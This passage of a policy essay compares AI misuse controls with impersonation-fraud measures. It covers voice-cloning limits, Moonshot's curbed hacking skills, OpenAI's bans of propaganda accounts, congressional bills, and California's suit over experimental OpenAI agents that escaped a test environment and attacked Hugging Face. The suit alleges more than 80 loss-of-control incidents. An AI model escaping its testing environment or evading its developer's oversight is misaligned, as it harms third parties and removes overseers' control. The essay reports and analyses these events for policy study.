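| During use | Refusals, monitoring | Script scanning, call blocking, payment checks | Works if the company can see the harmful step |
| Afterwards | Bans, public reports, lawsuits, liability | Kramer's fine, Lingo's settlement, British refunds | Changes companies more than individuals |

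### What can a developer do before release?

In March 2024, two months after the fake Biden call, OpenAI announced Voice Engine, a model that could copy a voice from a 15-second recording. The company limited access to a small group of partners, who had to obtain the speaker's consent and tell listeners that the voice was artificial. It also watermarked and monitored the output. A year later the model was still in limited preview. OpenAI has since let selected business customers create custom voices, but they must supply a recording of the speaker giving consent.

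This denied offenders only one tool among many, since ElevenLabs was already selling voice cloning and other companies later published free cloning models. If frontier models follow the same pattern, one developer's decision to withhold a capability protects the public only until a competitor offers it. That may take longer with frontier models, because few companies can afford to train one.

In October 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model whose hacking ability it had deliberately reduced. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the company removed hacking-related material from the training text and practice tasks while keeping general coding skills. K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws in a controlled environment, compared with 90.5% for a similar version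 without these precautions.

Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot's previous model had scored 33%. The score rose by 48 points with the precautions and would have risen by 57.5 without them, so the precautions prevented about a sixth of the increase. General coding skill probably accounts for much of the rest, since finding a flaw in a program requires understanding the program. A skilled user with enough computing power can also train the published model on the material that Moonshot left out.

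Moonshot says it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The frontier presumably includes models that companies keep on their own servers, so as those models get better at hacking, Moonshot could publish stronger models and still meet this aim.

### Do access checks and monitoring keep propagandists out?

On 8 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned the ChatGPT accounts behind two covert propaganda campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian. The Russian group ran a supposed research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Its local staff apparently did not know who employed them. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) describes two fake recordings that the group spread. In one, the Ukrainian consul in Ecuador seemed to insult Ecuadorians. In the other, which appeared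 during protests in Bolivia in May, a supposed employee of the state water company said the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The Iranian campaign invented at least seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles under their names in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets.

OpenAI does not allow access from Russia. The operators used VPNs, which make an internet connection appear to come from another country, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). A SIM box does roughly the same for a phone call. In Singapore, callers who could no longer fake a local number obtained real ones. A ban on users from one country will probably likewise change how determined operators get in more than whether they do.

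An identity check would make it harder for impersonators to open accounts, since each account would need a real person's documents. But someone has to do the check honestly, and AI developers have a reason to be lenient because they sell usage, just as phone companies earn more by carrying more calls. Strict checks also reduce honest users' privacy. Developers can limit that loss by checking only the customers who want the riskiest functions, much as OpenAI did with Voice Engine.

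Refusals would have stopped little of the Russian group's work. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unknown superior about matters such as wages, hiring and dismissals, which legitimate organizations also write about. In most cases, OpenAI did not see them use it to create propaganda. Some requests were more obviously deceptive, as the group also used the chatbot to create fake leaked documents, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026).

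Monitoring did better because OpenAI could read the reports together, and it concluded from them that the Russians controlled the research centre. Banks gain the same advantage by comparing a payment with the customer's earlier ones. A developer that monitors whole accounts will therefore probably catch more misuse than one that judges each request separately, but neither can monitor a model that people run on their own computers.

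### What do bans and public reports achieve?

Bans had little chance of preventing the harm in these two cases. The Bolivian government denied the water story in May, about five months before OpenAI announced the bans, although the company may have closed the accounts earlier. OpenAI also shared information with the authorities, but the operators worked from countries that are unlikely to extradite them.

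Bans have not ended such campaigns either. *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* (Paganini, 2026) reported in August on another Russian group, which promoted a fake index of countries' "sovereignty". OpenAI has published reports of this kind for two and a half years, according to its *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. These reports do not prove that the bans fail, because nobody knows how many campaigns would have started without them. As with fraud complaints, the number of bans also rises when a company looks harder.

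OpenAI's reports are more useful than the bans in that they rate each campaign's impact, from 1 to 6. Few have scored above 2. The Russian campaign scored 5 and the Iranian one 4, mainly because they reached mainstream audiences and prompted fact-checks and official denials. ElevenLabs and Speechify publish nothing comparable about impersonators. But OpenAI decides what to look for, what to publish and how to score it, so outsiders cannot work out what share of the campaigns it finds.

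The scores also measure attention rather than persuasion. The Iranian articles drew few comments or reactions. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign propaganda but considers it an open question whether the campaigns change public opinion. Fraud losses, by contrast, appear on victims' bank statements.

### What does California's suit against OpenAI test?

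In July 2026 experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued the company on 16 November.

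The suit is only marginally about misuse, because no OpenAI customer was misusing a model, but it tests whether a court can hold a developer responsible for damage its models do to third parties. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out safeguards during testing, missed signs that the agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta calls this a public nuisance and accuses the company of misleading the public about its precautions.

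*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has found. OpenAI says it has since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the allegations.

OpenAI resembles Lingo, the phone company that settled over the fake Biden calls, more than Steve Kramer, who has ignored his fine. Bonta knew whom to sue, and OpenAI operates in his state and can pay. OpenAI will probably respond to legal pressure too.

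A court order requiring OpenAI to change its testing may matter more than the money, because it would bind the company whatever the penalty. California's unfair competition law allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be at most $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it counted every misled customer, the total could be far larger. Bonta also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the practices he objects to.

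The suit also exposes a weakness of acting after harm has occurred. Bonta accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. A company knows far more about its risks than any regulator, and it can withhold that information once it expects a lawsuit. A standing duty to report incidents would give a regulator some of the facts before anyone sues.

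### What would the bills before Congress change?

None of the three main frontier AI bills in the US Congress had become law by early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of model testing, and let the government block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
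|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Lori Trahan | Adam Schiff | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Before release | No binding federal safety standards | Developer needs approval | Model must meet government standards |

The SAFE AI Act, which its sponsors outlined on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), combines control before release with liability afterwards. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but probably not a model writing a convincing email for a fraudster, because the model would be doing what its user intended.

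Trahan has also proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Britain's experience with bank refunds suggests going further by reducing what victims have to prove. British victims do not have to prove that the bank did anything wrong, so they usually get their money back within days. A victim of AI misuse who had to prove in court which model an offender used would face the same obstacle as someone trying to sue a voice-cloning company.

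Another proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July, would require developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). This could work for a model on the developer's own servers, but not for copies that other people have downloaded.

The impersonation record bears most directly on who should test frontier models. Phone companies grade their own callers, and they gave top grades to many calls that could not have qualified for them. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has circulated a draft bill that would let AI companies pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that evaluators would have to report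 an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. This duty is a safeguard, but an evaluator who wants to be hired again would still have a reason to avoid finding such a risk. Evaluators whom the government employs or assigns would not have that reason.

Anthropic's draft would let the government block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. The draft does not cover fraud, and even the $893 million in AI-labelled losses that Americans reported to the FBI in 2025 would fall below the damage threshold. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. Anthropic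 calls its proposals sensible policies that Congress should act on.

### Where does the comparison with impersonation break down?

Impersonation is common enough that a bank seeing thousands of frauds a year can change a rule and find out within months whether losses fell. The worst misuse of a frontier model, such as help with a biological weapon, may happen once or never. Ten years without a catastrophe would still be consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a risk as high as 26% a year, because a 74% chance of a safe year gives about a 5% chance of ten in a row. Regulators who wait for a record like the one on fraud may therefore learn very little until it is too late. They can count warning signs instead, such as escapes during testing, but nobody knows how many of those to expect for each disaster.

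Victims of impersonation can recover some of their losses if a bank freezes the money within a few hours, so fraud prevention can be imperfect. Because no equivalent exists for a disease that has begun to spread, the case for acting early is stronger for misuse that could start an outbreak than for fraud.

Phone companies can block a number and OpenAI can close an account, but nobody can recall an open-weight model that others have copied, as Microsoft found with VibeVoice. Every control that depends on the developer therefore has to work before the developer publishes the weights.

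The impersonation record probably understates how well liability would work against AI companies, because a large developer can pay a fine that an anonymous voice cloner cannot. But a developer's assets still limit what liability can deter. Suppose a model has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in harm, for an expected harm of $1 billion. If the developer could pay at most $500 billion, its expected liability would be only $50 million. It would then have no financial reason to spend $200 million on a safeguard that removed the risk, even though the benefit to society would be five times the cost. For harm on the scale of ordinary fraud, the same company could pay in full, so its expected liability would match the expected harm.

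Finally, an impersonator can choose among dozens of cloning services and free models, while few companies build frontier models. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that Representative Scott Franklin, who helped to introduce the original FRONTIER Act in July, made this point in its favour. Rules for a handful of companies are easier to enforce, and offenders have fewer places to go. However, Moonshot, which is based in Beijing, says that its Kimi K3.1 Pro rivals the best American models at coding, and an American regulator cannot license it. A foreign developer that publishes its weights may be as hard to reach as the foreign phone companies where many tracebacks end.

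### Should the law punish misuse or control the models?

People who would punish harmful use rather than restrict models can point out that a general-purpose model has no single purpose to regulate. Most of the text the Russian group requested was office paperwork, and the coding skill that helps a thief find a software flaw also helps the owner find it. Moonshot argues similarly that publishing weights helps more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention. Unlike punishment, a ban on release takes the model away from honest users too. Existing law is often sufficient, as it was against David Anthony Sanchez, who impersonated a streamer.

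But such convictions are rare, and Sanchez was within easy reach of American police. Propagandists working for a foreign state are even less likely to face a court. Leaving models alone is a reasonable policy for common misuse that causes limited, partly recoverable harm, provided that the companies offenders use, such as banks and platforms, have duties of their own. It is a poor policy for harm that must not happen even once.

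Advocates of control before release start from that last kind of harm. They argue that testing a model once, before it reaches millions of people, is the only measure that covers every later user, including those who download it. They also distrust voluntary promises. In a September 2026 letter to the leaders of the US Senate, published by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports and other groups wrote that the companies' new transparency goes only as far as the companies allow. They asked for binding standards and mandatory independent audits. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) draws the same lesson from social media, where Schiff thinks Congress failed by letting companies regulate themselves. The record of the cloning services supports these advocates, since most services still had no real check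 on consent a year after the fake Biden call.

Opponents can answer that a test finds only what the testers think of, and that withholding a model achieves little if somebody else releases a similar one, as happened with Voice Engine. A false alarm would also keep a useful model from the people who defend computer systems as well as those who attack them. These are good reasons to keep the list of blocked capabilities short, but weaker reasons to do without testing, because even a delay of some months gives banks, hospitals and software companies time to prepare. Other governments may also impose limits. In October, China proposed draft measures that would ban exports of AI technology that generates malware and restrict exports of AI tools that find software flaws.

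The way a developer releases a model should therefore determine how strictly it is tested beforehand. If the model stays on the company's servers, the company can still respond to a mistake in testing by refusing requests, closing accounts or shutting the model down, and liability gives it a reason to do so. A lighter test may be enough, except for capabilities that could cause irreversible harm. Once the weights are public, the developer can do none of these things, so the same model needs a stricter test before publication. None of the three bills would require this soon. The SAFE AI Act would almost immediately give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt a model, but most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months, and any weights published in the meantime will stay public.
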